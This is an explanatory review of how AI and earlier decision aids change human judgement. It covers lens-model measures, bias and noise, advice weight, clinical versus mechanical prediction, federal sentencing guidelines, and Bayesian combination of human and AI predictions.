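# How AI decision-support systems change human judgement and decision making

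## Cues, weights, accuracy and consistency: how judgement with an aid is measured

An AI decision-support system is a program that gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation about a case but leaves the decision to them. Judges see such predictions before deciding whether to release defendants, doctors see them while reading scans, and many office workers now ask a chatbot before settling on an answer. Most of the measures in use today come from psychologists who studied judgement with and without aids decades before this software existed. The measures cover three things that an aid can change: which facts people attend to, how often they are right, and how far they agree with each other and with their own earlier judgements.

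### A report of abuse, without and with a score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe how a large Colorado county sorts reports of child abuse and neglect. Someone, such as a teacher, phones a hotline. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reviews the report. One of them looks up the family's history with the agency while another types notes, and they discuss criminal records and what earlier investigators found. They then decide whether to send an investigator, which they do in about 30 percent of cases.

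With the aid, the team also opens one more screen, usually after someone has read the allegation aloud. The screen shows a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score most prominent. In a corner, it shows the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years: under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The model relies mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. It does not use the allegation, and the workers could have looked up nearly everything it does use.

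A cue is a piece of information about a case that a person can use to judge it, such as an earlier report, a bruise, or the fact that the caller is a parent going through a divorce. The score is also a cue, but an unusual one, because it summarises other cues the team already has.

Cue weight is how much a person's judgement moves when one cue changes and the others stay the same. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed screening meetings in another Colorado county. Workers there gave a parent's drinking little weight by itself, but a great deal if the child reported that the parent drove her around drunk. Researchers usually work out such weights from a series of actual judgements instead of asking people for them. One reason is that practitioners' decisions depart from their own organisation's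 guidelines, according to earlier evidence cited in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares language models with organisations.

Accuracy is how closely judgements match the true state or the later outcome. It is hard to measure in child protection because much maltreatment never comes to light, and because the agency itself decides whether to remove a child from home, which is the outcome the model predicts. Grimon and Mills used hospital records as an independent check.

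Consistency is the degree to which similar cases get similar judgements, whether from one person over time or from different people. In the Colorado county, three or four teams meet each morning, and a report could go to any of them. If the judgement depends on which team gets the report, there is noise, which is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case.

### Predicting harm and deciding what to do about it

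A score of 15 is a prediction, and it does not settle whether anyone should visit the family. *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019), written for medicine, separates four things that people tend to conflate: the prediction, the set of possible actions, the values placed on the outcomes (the "utility function") and the rule that turns a prediction into an action. The textbook rule, which *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) applies to bank loans, is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

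Suppose, for simplicity, that 14 percent is the chance of serious harm and that an investigation always prevents it. Suppose also that the burden of an investigation, including the family's loss of liberty and the workers' time, is 1 unit. If the harm is 10 units, the team should investigate whenever its chance is above 10 percent, so it should investigate here. If the harm is 5 units, the threshold rises to 20 percent and the team should not investigate, even though the prediction is the same. The threshold is also 20 percent if the harm is 10 units but investigations prevent it only half the time.

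That last variation matters in practice. Grimon and Mills point out that the model estimates the level of risk, whereas a worker can also ask how much good another visit would do. By law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (Bontempi, 2023) used theory and simulations and found that misjudging the values can do as much damage as misjudging the probabilities, sometimes more. An aid that improves the prediction might also disturb how people weigh values, which Green and Chen tested in an experiment.

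### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought of cues as a lens through which people look at something they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist guessing a skyscraper's height from its number of floors and the buildings next to it. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to the study of clinical judgement and introduced an equation for it (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

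To use the equation, a researcher collects many cases, and for each one records the cues, the person's judgement and the true outcome. The researcher then fits two formulas. One predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the cues, and the other predicts the person's judgement from a weighted sum of the same cues. Accuracy here means the correlation between judgements and outcomes, and it breaks down like this:

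accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the terms with an example in which doctors rated the severity of a cancer from biopsy slides and researchers compared the ratings with how long the patients lived. Re is the correlation between survival and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts it, so it measures how predictable survival is from the slides, whoever reads them. Rs, which Scholten and colleagues write as Ri, is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is high when similar slides get similar ratings. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it is high when the doctor relies on the features that are associated with survival. C is the correlation between what the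 two sums leave unexplained, and it is positive when the doctor picks up something real that the sums miss.

The drunk driver is an example of what can end up in C. A weighted sum gives drinking and driving a fixed number of points each, so it misses that the two together are much worse than either alone.

If C is 0, G is 0.9 and Re is 0.8, the person has nearly the right weights and works with fairly informative cues. With an Rs of 0.7, their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. If Rs rises to 0.95, accuracy rises to 0.68, even though the person has learned nothing new about the world and only applies what they already knew more consistently. With perfect consistency, accuracy would be 0.72, which is the result of replacing the person with a formula fitted to their own judgements. Researchers call this replacement "bootstrapping", and it was among the early arguments for using formulas.

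An aid that makes a person more consistent can make them less accurate if they stop using knowledge that the formula lacks. Suppose G and Re are unchanged, Rs is again 0.7 without the aid, and C is 0.5. The second half of the equation then adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.21, which brings accuracy to 0.72. If the aid raises Rs to 0.95 but the person stops using the extra knowledge, C drops to 0 and accuracy falls to 0.68, because part of what had looked like inconsistency was knowledge. With these numbers, the aid lowers accuracy if C was above about 0.42 without it.

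The average C cited by Kaufmann and colleagues is lower, at 0.08, and would add only about 0.03 to accuracy in this example. But the typical study behind that average gave people a fixed set of cues and put the same cues into the formula, so people had little knowledge that the formula lacked. The Colorado score omits the current allegation, so workers there probably have much more to contribute beyond the score's inputs.

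Rs describes one person at a time, so two people can each have an Rs of 1 and still disagree constantly, because each applies a different formula perfectly. The equation also assumes that a person's weights stay fixed across all the cases. Scholten and colleagues object that it therefore cannot show when someone changes how they use a cue, which is a drawback for studying people who are getting used to an aid.

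### Bias and noise

A correlation does not register every kind of error. A worker who overstates every risk by ten percentage points has the same correlation with the outcomes as one who gets every risk exactly right. Mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between judgement and truth, does pick up the difference, and it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

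Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called the equation that combines the two into overall error "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

Suppose the true risk in a case is 20 percent, and five workers estimate it at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent. Their average is 30, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The squared distances of their estimates from that average have a mean of 50, so total error is 100 plus 50, or 150. An aid that moved all five estimates to 30 would cut total error to 100, but one that moved them all to 35 would raise it to 225, even though the workers would then agree perfectly.

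Noise is practical to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do the same job and compares their judgements. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual difference was about 55 percent.

Averaging several people's judgements also reduces noise, but only the part that is independent from person to person. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a panel of twelve whose individual leanings correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together. Averaging reduces their random error to 0.29 of one member's, but it reduces their leanings only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent people would. Twelve people who all look at the same score might have similarly correlated leanings. Arbuzov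 counts any lasting tendency of a judge as bias, even one that no colleague shares, whereas Kahneman counts stable differences between colleagues as noise. The definition of noise given above follows Kahneman.

### How far advice moves a person

When the aid offers a number, researchers often ask for an estimate before and after the person sees it. The advice weight is the share of the distance that the person moves:

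advice weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A worker who first puts the risk at 10 percent, sees a prediction of 30 percent and settles on 16 percent has moved 6 of a possible 20 points, which is an advice weight of 0.3. This is close to the weight people usually give advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers described as low in quality, 37 percent towards neutral ones and 48 percent towards good ones. Pathologists working with an AI system in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had an average advice weight of 0.51.

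The measure fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. The researchers in the pathology study had to drop those cases, although the agreement may well have made the person more confident. When the two numbers are close, a tiny adjustment can produce an enormous ratio. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how much the handling of these problems matters. Weights fitted across all the forecasts were 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. When the researchers instead averaged the ratios, leaving out cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart and limiting each ratio to between 0 and 1, they got 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. Advice weights from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they were calculated the same way.

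A high advice weight is also neither good nor bad in itself. Someone who moves halfway towards every prediction can have the same average weight as someone who adopts the good predictions and ignores the bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes these cases by separately measuring what people lose by following the AI too much or too little and what they lose by failing to tell situations apart.

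### What different aids put in front of a person

A decision aid is any tool that informs a decision a person still makes. Traditional aids are checklists, point scores, guidelines, hand-built formulas and rule-based programs, all with rules that people wrote or can read. Kahneman's example is the Apgar score for newborns, which he credits with almost perfectly removing noise among physicians. An aid like this lists the cues to check and often sets how much each should count.

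A predictive model learns from past data to estimate an outcome for a new case. The user generally sees a risk score, a number that stands for the estimated chance of something bad, but not the cues and weights behind it. The mathematics can be simple. The Colorado model is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted cues much as a point score does. But a computer set the weights using about 500,000 past records, and the county does not disclose which of several hundred candidate features the model uses. Workers who saw a high score got no explanation for it.

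A language model can give reasons along with its answer. The reasons may point the person to a fact they had missed or make a minor fact sound important, so they can change how much weight the person gives each cue even when the person rejects the answer. An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work, such as a data analysis, on someone's behalf. The person may see only the finished analysis and not the records behind it, in which case the agent has chosen the cues.

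Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that an AI screen is better understood as a collection of cues than as a single recommendation to accept or reject. They used eight kinds of information to build screens for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One screen showed both the patient's predicted risk of needing a second drug and how often similar patients had received the plan the doctor was considering. If doctors decide differently with a screen like that, any part of it could have caused the change.

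### What each kind of study can establish

Laboratory experiments are the best place to measure cue weights, because the researcher controls the cues and can repeat a case to check for noise, but they are less realistic. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses judged simulated patients less accurately than the same kind of cases on paper. Their consistency held up, but G, the match between their weights and the right ones, fell, so a paper exercise can overstate people's knowledge. Other aspects of the set-up matter too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a prediction as depending partly on the experiment's design.

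Randomised field trials can show that access to an aid changed real outcomes, but they are weaker at showing why, or what happens as people get used to the aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define an immediate effect (the aid's effect the first time someone uses it), a habituation effect (the difference that earlier use makes) and a global effect (the sum of the two). If an aid adds five correct decisions per hundred on first use, and habituation reduces that gain by three, the global effect is two. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. Most trials cannot separate these effects. For example, Grimon and Mills assigned the score to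 households at random, so the same workers handled households with and without it, and anything the workers learned from the score could have carried over to the households without one.

Administrative records cover far more decisions, often over years, but the aid was not assigned at random, and other things may have changed when it was introduced. Some researchers address this by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff in the score. This can provide convincing evidence about cases near the cutoff, but little about the rest.

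Direct observation can record what quantitative measures miss. Eiermann and colleagues quote a worker who called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and had no idea what to do with it. However, their transcripts cover 207 reports from one county, and the staff knew that researchers were recording the meetings. Transcripts also cannot capture a change of mind that nobody voices.

Meta-analyses pool many studies and are the best guide to what usually happens, but their averages can hide large differences between studies. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, the correlation between judgement and outcome ranged from about zero, for pathologists rating biopsy slides, to 0.98, for students forecasting sales.

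## What was learned from checklists, formulas and guidelines

The oldest research on decision aids compares a person with a formula when both have the same facts about a case. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls the formula's method "mechanical" and the person's "clinical", meaning that someone thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. Paul Meehl had opened the debate in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies in which formulas predicted better than trained clinicians. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had predicted better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg soon disputed that one.

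### Formulas against experts

One comparison of a formula with human judgement used graduate students in the University of Oregon's psychology department. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students admitted a few years earlier. A formula that used each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. The comparison is shaky because only 23 of the students had committee ratings on the same scale. The committee had also already turned away the applicants it thought weakest, which probably lowered its own correlation more than the formula's.

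*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later provided much broader evidence by pooling studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. The two were about equally good in the rest. A formula's advantage is therefore usually modest, but formulas are seldom much worse than clinicians, and they cost much less to run than a committee.

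Dawes limits the claim to cases where the clinician and the formula use the same information and it can be coded as numbers, so the claim does not cover a clinician who knows something the formula leaves out.

### Why crude formulas work

A "proper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights come from past outcomes. Dawes was more interested in "improper" models, whose weights come from somewhere else. They might all be equal, for example, or come from an expert's own judgements, as in bootstrapping. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan even tried random weights. For each of five studies, they put the cues on a common scale, fixed only the direction in which each cue should count, and generated 10,000 formulas. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

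| What people predicted | People | Formula fitted to each person | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
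| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The formula fitted to people's own judgements beat those people in every row of the table, and in the Illinois study it beat every judge. The usual explanation is that the formula weighs the cues as the person does, but without the person's inconsistency. The random-weights column complicates this explanation, because if random weights do about as well as the judge's own, the judge's particular weights contribute little. The benefit comes from knowing which cues matter and in which direction, and then adding them up the same way every time.

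The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double and one that counts the second one double still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in their sample. Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 past cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. In the table, they clearly do better only for psychosis and neurosis, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 test scores. The studies of grades had 90 students and 10 cues. Modern predictive models often have hundreds of thousands of cases, so fitting can improve them more.

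Dawes knew of one published exception to the bootstrapping finding that formulas fitted to people's judgements predict better than the people do. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The loan officers were right 74 percent of the time, and the formulas fitted to their judgements were right 72 percent of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios and found that most of the formulas beat their loan officers. But the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, was right 80 percent of the time, and only nine of the loan officers did better.

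People are much better at finding cues than at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors recorded the individual features they saw on biopsy slides and gave each slide an overall rating. The overall ratings did not predict survival, but the features did once Einhorn put them into a regression. This suggests that experts gain more from a formula, which combines cues, than from a checklist, which reminds them where to look, although a checklist can still catch things they forget.

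### Five decades of lens-model studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, reviews studies that used the lens-model equation. It covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.

In the working paper, the average accuracy of people's judgements was 0.55. The match between people's weights and the best weights (G) averaged 0.81, the consistency of their judgements (Rs) averaged 0.80, and the predictability of the outcome from the cues (Re) averaged 0.79. Replacing people with formulas fitted to their judgements would have raised average accuracy to 0.64.

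These averages also give a rough idea of what different aids could achieve. If people kept their existing weights but applied them with perfect consistency, the result would be 0.81 × 0.79, or 0.64. If they had perfect weights but their existing consistency, it would be 0.79 × 0.80, or 0.63. An aid could therefore gain about as much by correcting the weights as by removing the inconsistency. Doing both would give 0.79, the most a weighted sum of those cues can achieve. Going further would require better cues or a better way of combining them than a weighted sum.

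People in these studies were less accurate on average with more than three cues (0.51) than with two (0.63), mainly because their weights were further from the right ones. Among the tasks with more than three cues, people were more accurate when they had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.62) than when the researchers supplied them (0.46), even though their judgements were less consistent. These tasks also differed in other ways, so the search may not explain the gap. Across all the tasks, people who found their own cues also showed more knowledge that the weighted sum did not capture, with an average C of 0.13 against 0.03. Bootstrapping had a smaller advantage when people found their own cues, and also when the judges had more expertise.

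Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for the difficulty of the tasks, experts were no more accurate than novices, though the experts were more consistent. Practice did help. People learned faster when they were told how the cues related to the outcome, but telling them the outcome of each case did not detectably speed up their learning. A printed list of weights shows how the cues relate to the outcome, whereas a risk score alone does not.

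Kaufmann and colleagues object that earlier meta-analyses of this kind did not correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies, which can distort the averages and the apparent differences between tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth also assumed that C was zero in the many experiments that did not report it, which they considered reasonable given how experimenters had generated the data.

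### Giving the formula to a person

All these results concern formulas that replace people, whereas a decision aid leaves the person in charge. Dawes found that people with a good formula often declined to use it. Four universities he knew of used a linear model to select applicants, but only for a first cut, after which they went back to judgement. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. A dean argued that "twice nothing is nothing" in dismissing a formula whose correlation with later faculty ratings was 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee.

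One of Dawes's explanations is that everyday experience makes people's judgement look better than it is. A waiter who expects a poor tip gives worse service, gets a poor tip and feels vindicated. Admissions officers see the students they admitted do well, partly because the programme is good, and they never see how the rejected applicants would have done.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen tested this reluctance directly in *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task* (1986). They gave people a simple rule that was right most of the time, such as one for judging from a student's grades whether the student had graduated with honours. People offered money for good performance followed the rule less and did worse. In a second experiment, about baseball, people who knew a lot about the sport followed the rule less than people with moderate knowledge, and were less accurate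 but more confident. Following such a rule means accepting its visible mistakes, and both money and expertise seem to make people try to avoid them.

Other people use an aid willingly, but to save themselves work. In *The Use of Information in Decision Making* (1992), Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat gave people computer tools that made it easier to compare options. The tools could have led people to consider more information, but people who had them considered no more than people who didn't, and made the decision with less effort.

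In their theory of technology dominance (1998), Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton tried to predict who would rely on a decision aid, and with what result. They expected inexperienced people to rely on it readily, and experienced people to do so mainly when the task was complex, they knew the aid well and it worked the way they did. They saw a danger when the aid contained far more expertise than its user had, because the user could not tell when it was wrong. They also expected professionals who relied on an aid for a long time to lose skill.

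Tests of the theory have come mostly from accounting and auditing. In an experiment with insolvency practitioners, Arnold, Sutton and two colleagues (2004) found that an expert system improved the judgements of experienced people and worsened those of novices. In the baseball experiment, by contrast, knowledgeable people benefited less from the aid. The two results are compatible if knowledge makes people both less willing to follow an aid and better at using its advice. Whether knowledge helps would then depend on how often the aid makes errors that an expert can detect.

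### Sentencing guidelines and the gap between judges

The best evidence on consistency comes from American federal courts. Until 1987, a judge could choose almost any sentence within the wide limits that Congress had set for each crime. A study published in 1974 gave 50 judges the same case files. In one case, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison, and the most severe chose 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The study may have exaggerated the disagreement, because the judges had only paper files and made different assumptions about parole, but it helped persuade Congress to act.

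The Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, consist mainly of a grid of 258 boxes. The defendant's past convictions determine the column, and the seriousness of the offence, which the judge works out under detailed rules, determines the row. Each box gives a range of sentences, with a maximum 25 percent above the minimum. A judge could depart from the range if the prosecutor asked for the defendant's help in another case to be rewarded, or if the judge could show that the case was unusual.

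The sentencing guidelines fixed which cues judges were to use and how much weight most of them carried. They also excluded some cues. For years, judges in most cases were not supposed to consider factors such as a traumatic upbringing or untreated mental illness (Meixner, 2026, *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*).

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) examined how sentencing guidelines affected disagreement between judges. Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over enough cases each judge should see a similar mix, and differences in their average sentences should come from the judges themselves. The study used 77,201 cases from 26 courthouse offices. In 1986–87, the expected gap between two judges in the same office was 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank proportionally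 less in months than as a percentage of the average sentence because sentences had become longer.

Before the guidelines, judges' severity in one two-year period correlated at 0.7 or higher with their severity in the next. Much of the disagreement between judges therefore came from lasting differences in how harsh they were. A shared rule can reduce these differences even if each judge is already consistent from day to day.

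It is unclear how much of the fall the guidelines caused. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 were not covered by the guidelines. The study also measured the sentences judges announced rather than the time prisoners served, which parole boards may already have evened out before the guidelines by using a grid of their own. But a second before-and-after study, *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999), also found a fall, with the identity of the judge accounting for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95.

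These studies did not measure whether the sentences were right. For example, the guidelines set very different sentences for equal amounts of crack and powder cocaine. If every judge followed them, the judges would agree perfectly, however unjust that difference was.

In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and in 2007 it further weakened appeal courts' control over judges who departed from them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, again relied on the random assignment of cases. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than the court's average received a sentence 2.6 months longer. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months. These figures are not comparable with the 4.9 months in the earlier study, which measured the gap between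 two typical judges.

Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less anchored to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked under the mandatory system (Yang, 2014, published version). Judges who have worked under a binding rule may therefore keep following it out of habit after it stops being binding. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found a similar pattern in racial disparities, which were larger after *Booker* among the newly appointed judges. Prosecutors also contributed to the gap between judges, because they appeared to decide whether to bring mandatory-minimum charges partly based on which judge had the case.

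The wider differences have lasted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within 30 cities from 2005 to 2017 and concluded that the growth in differences had slowed after 2011 but generally persisted. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. It found that judges' median sentences differed by more than 60 months in five courthouses and were identical in seven. Some of the largest gaps may be partly due to chance, since a judge needed only 50 cases to be included.

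After *Booker*, judges still had the same sentencing grid but could depart from it more freely, and the gap between their sentences doubled. An aid's effect on consistency can therefore depend as much on the rules for overriding it as on what it recommends. Another test began in 2025, when the Commission removed all its guidance on defendants' backgrounds, leaving each judge to decide alone how much a traumatic childhood should count.

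### Decisions with several aims

Some decisions involve conflicting aims as well as uncertain facts. Methods known as multi-criteria analysis or structured decision making handle the two separately. Dawes recounts how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman did this for the Denver police in 1974. The police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that these bullets caused much worse injuries. The two sides argued about which bullet to buy, and each brought its own ballistics experts.

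Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker from shooting back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these aims without having to say which bullet was best. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one, and was less likely to injure people than either that one or the one the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

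The choice of weights mattered less than one might expect. All but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight. Much of the benefit came from changing the cues, which led people to compare the bullets' consequences instead of their brands.

The evidence of success is that everyone agreed on the chosen bullet and the experts' ratings favoured it. Dawes reports no comparison of actual injuries before and after the change. There is also little evidence about the outcomes of such methods in public agencies, partly because an agency often makes a given decision only once, and partly because people who disagree about aims will also disagree about whether the decision turned out well.

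### What a new aid has to beat

In the 1970s, an equally weighted sum of a few cues could already predict better than unaided people. To show that machine learning adds something, researchers therefore need to compare an AI system with a simple formula that uses the same cues, or show that the system uses cues that nobody could previously code, such as patterns in a scan or in pages of notes. People also overrode much older aids when they should have followed them, and used them to save effort, so neither behaviour is new with AI.

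The guidelines set a high standard for improving consistency. The gap between judges fell by about a third while the guidelines were binding, partly because of mandatory minimums, and widened again when they became advisory. Most AI systems only advise, so an equally large and lasting fall in disagreement among people free to ignore the system would be a new result. It would be more valuable if their judgements also became more accurate.

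The effect on cues is harder to compare. A judge can read in the guidelines how much a past conviction counts, and can object to it. A social worker who sees a score of 15 cannot see or challenge how much each fact counted, and may not know whether the score already includes the facts they are about to add. Researchers therefore have to establish how people combine the score with what they already know.

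## Formal models of a person who receives a prediction

Researchers need a standard to judge how well people combine an AI's prediction with their own knowledge. The usual one is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Without a standard, an experiment can show that people's judgements moved towards the prediction, but not whether they moved too far.

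### Combining two probabilities

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60 percent gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and a probability of 80 percent gives odds of 4.

Suppose half of the patients who have a certain scan have a disease, so the odds before anyone looks at the scan (the "prior odds") are 1. A doctor looks at one patient's scan and puts the chance of disease at 60 percent, while an AI puts it at 80 percent. Suppose both estimates are reliable, so that, for example, 80 percent of the patients to whom the AI gives an 80 percent chance have the disease.

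The doctor's evidence raised the odds from 1 to 1.5. Statisticians call this factor of 1.5 the likelihood ratio, because the evidence is 1.5 times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it. The AI's evidence has a ratio of 4. The rule for combining them is:

final odds = prior odds × AI's ratio × ratio for whatever the doctor's evidence adds to the AI's

The last term depends on how much the two sets of evidence overlap. If they are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it, the doctor's evidence keeps its full ratio of 1.5, and the final odds are 1 × 4 × 1.5 = 6, a probability of 86 percent. If the AI already used everything the doctor saw, the last ratio is 1 and the probability is 80 percent.

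The AI's information and the person's often overlap only partly. The Colorado score covers a family's history but not the current allegation. Suppose a social worker's ratio of 1.5 is the product of 1.2 for the history and 1.25 for the allegation. The worker should multiply the AI's odds by only the 1.25, which gives odds of 5, or 83 percent.

Averaging the two probabilities can produce a large error when the condition is rare. If 10 percent of patients have the disease, and the doctor estimates a 20 percent chance that this patient has it while the AI, using independent evidence, estimates 30 percent, the average is 25 percent. The correct combined estimate is 49 percent, because the doctor and the AI each have separate evidence that this patient is at much higher risk than most.

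### Two ways to get it wrong

Automation neglect means giving the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. A standard way to write this in the formula is to raise the AI's ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which moves it closer to 1. A power of 0.5, for example, turns the AI's 4 into a 2. Correlation neglect means treating the AI's prediction and one's own information as independent when they overlap. In the formula, the person keeps the full 1.5 in the last term when it should be closer to 1. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found both errors among radiologists.

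The errors can partly cancel. Suppose the AI has used everything the doctor saw, so the right answer is 80 percent. A doctor who starts at 60 percent and makes only the error of correlation neglect ends up at 86 percent. If the doctor also halves the AI's weight, as just described, the answer falls to 75 percent. But if the doctor starts at 40 percent, both errors pull the answer down. Correlation neglect alone gives 73 percent, and the two together give 57 percent. A doctor who makes both errors could therefore seem quite competent except when the AI's prediction conflicts with their own judgement, which is when its advice matters most.

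If the doctor who started at 60 percent gave the AI's 80 percent the typical weight of a third to a half, the doctor would end up at 67 to 70 percent, which is too low whether or not the evidence overlaps. But this is a mistake only if the doctor has good reason to believe the AI's 80 percent is reliable.

Bayes' rule describes what people should do, so no behaviour can refute it, but claims that people make the two errors can be tested. If people with independent evidence moved their odds by the AI's full ratio, that would count against automation neglect. If people gave their own evidence less weight when researchers fed more of it to the AI while keeping the AI's accuracy the same, that would count against correlation neglect. The test is simplest when the overlap is complete. In the loan task that *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) used to test simplified AI scores, the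 loan specialists' own assessments added nothing to the AI's, so the best estimate was the AI's number.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Often the AI gives an answer rather than a probability, and the person must choose between that answer and their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and three colleagues, defines reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. Other researchers usually call reliance appropriate if people accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues object that this definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When a person with AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's mistakes, which looks like relying on it too much.

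To illustrate their alternative, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 sharp scans but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and always following the doctor gives 40. Following the AI on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones gives 80, so choosing well could yield up to 20 more right answers than always following the AI.

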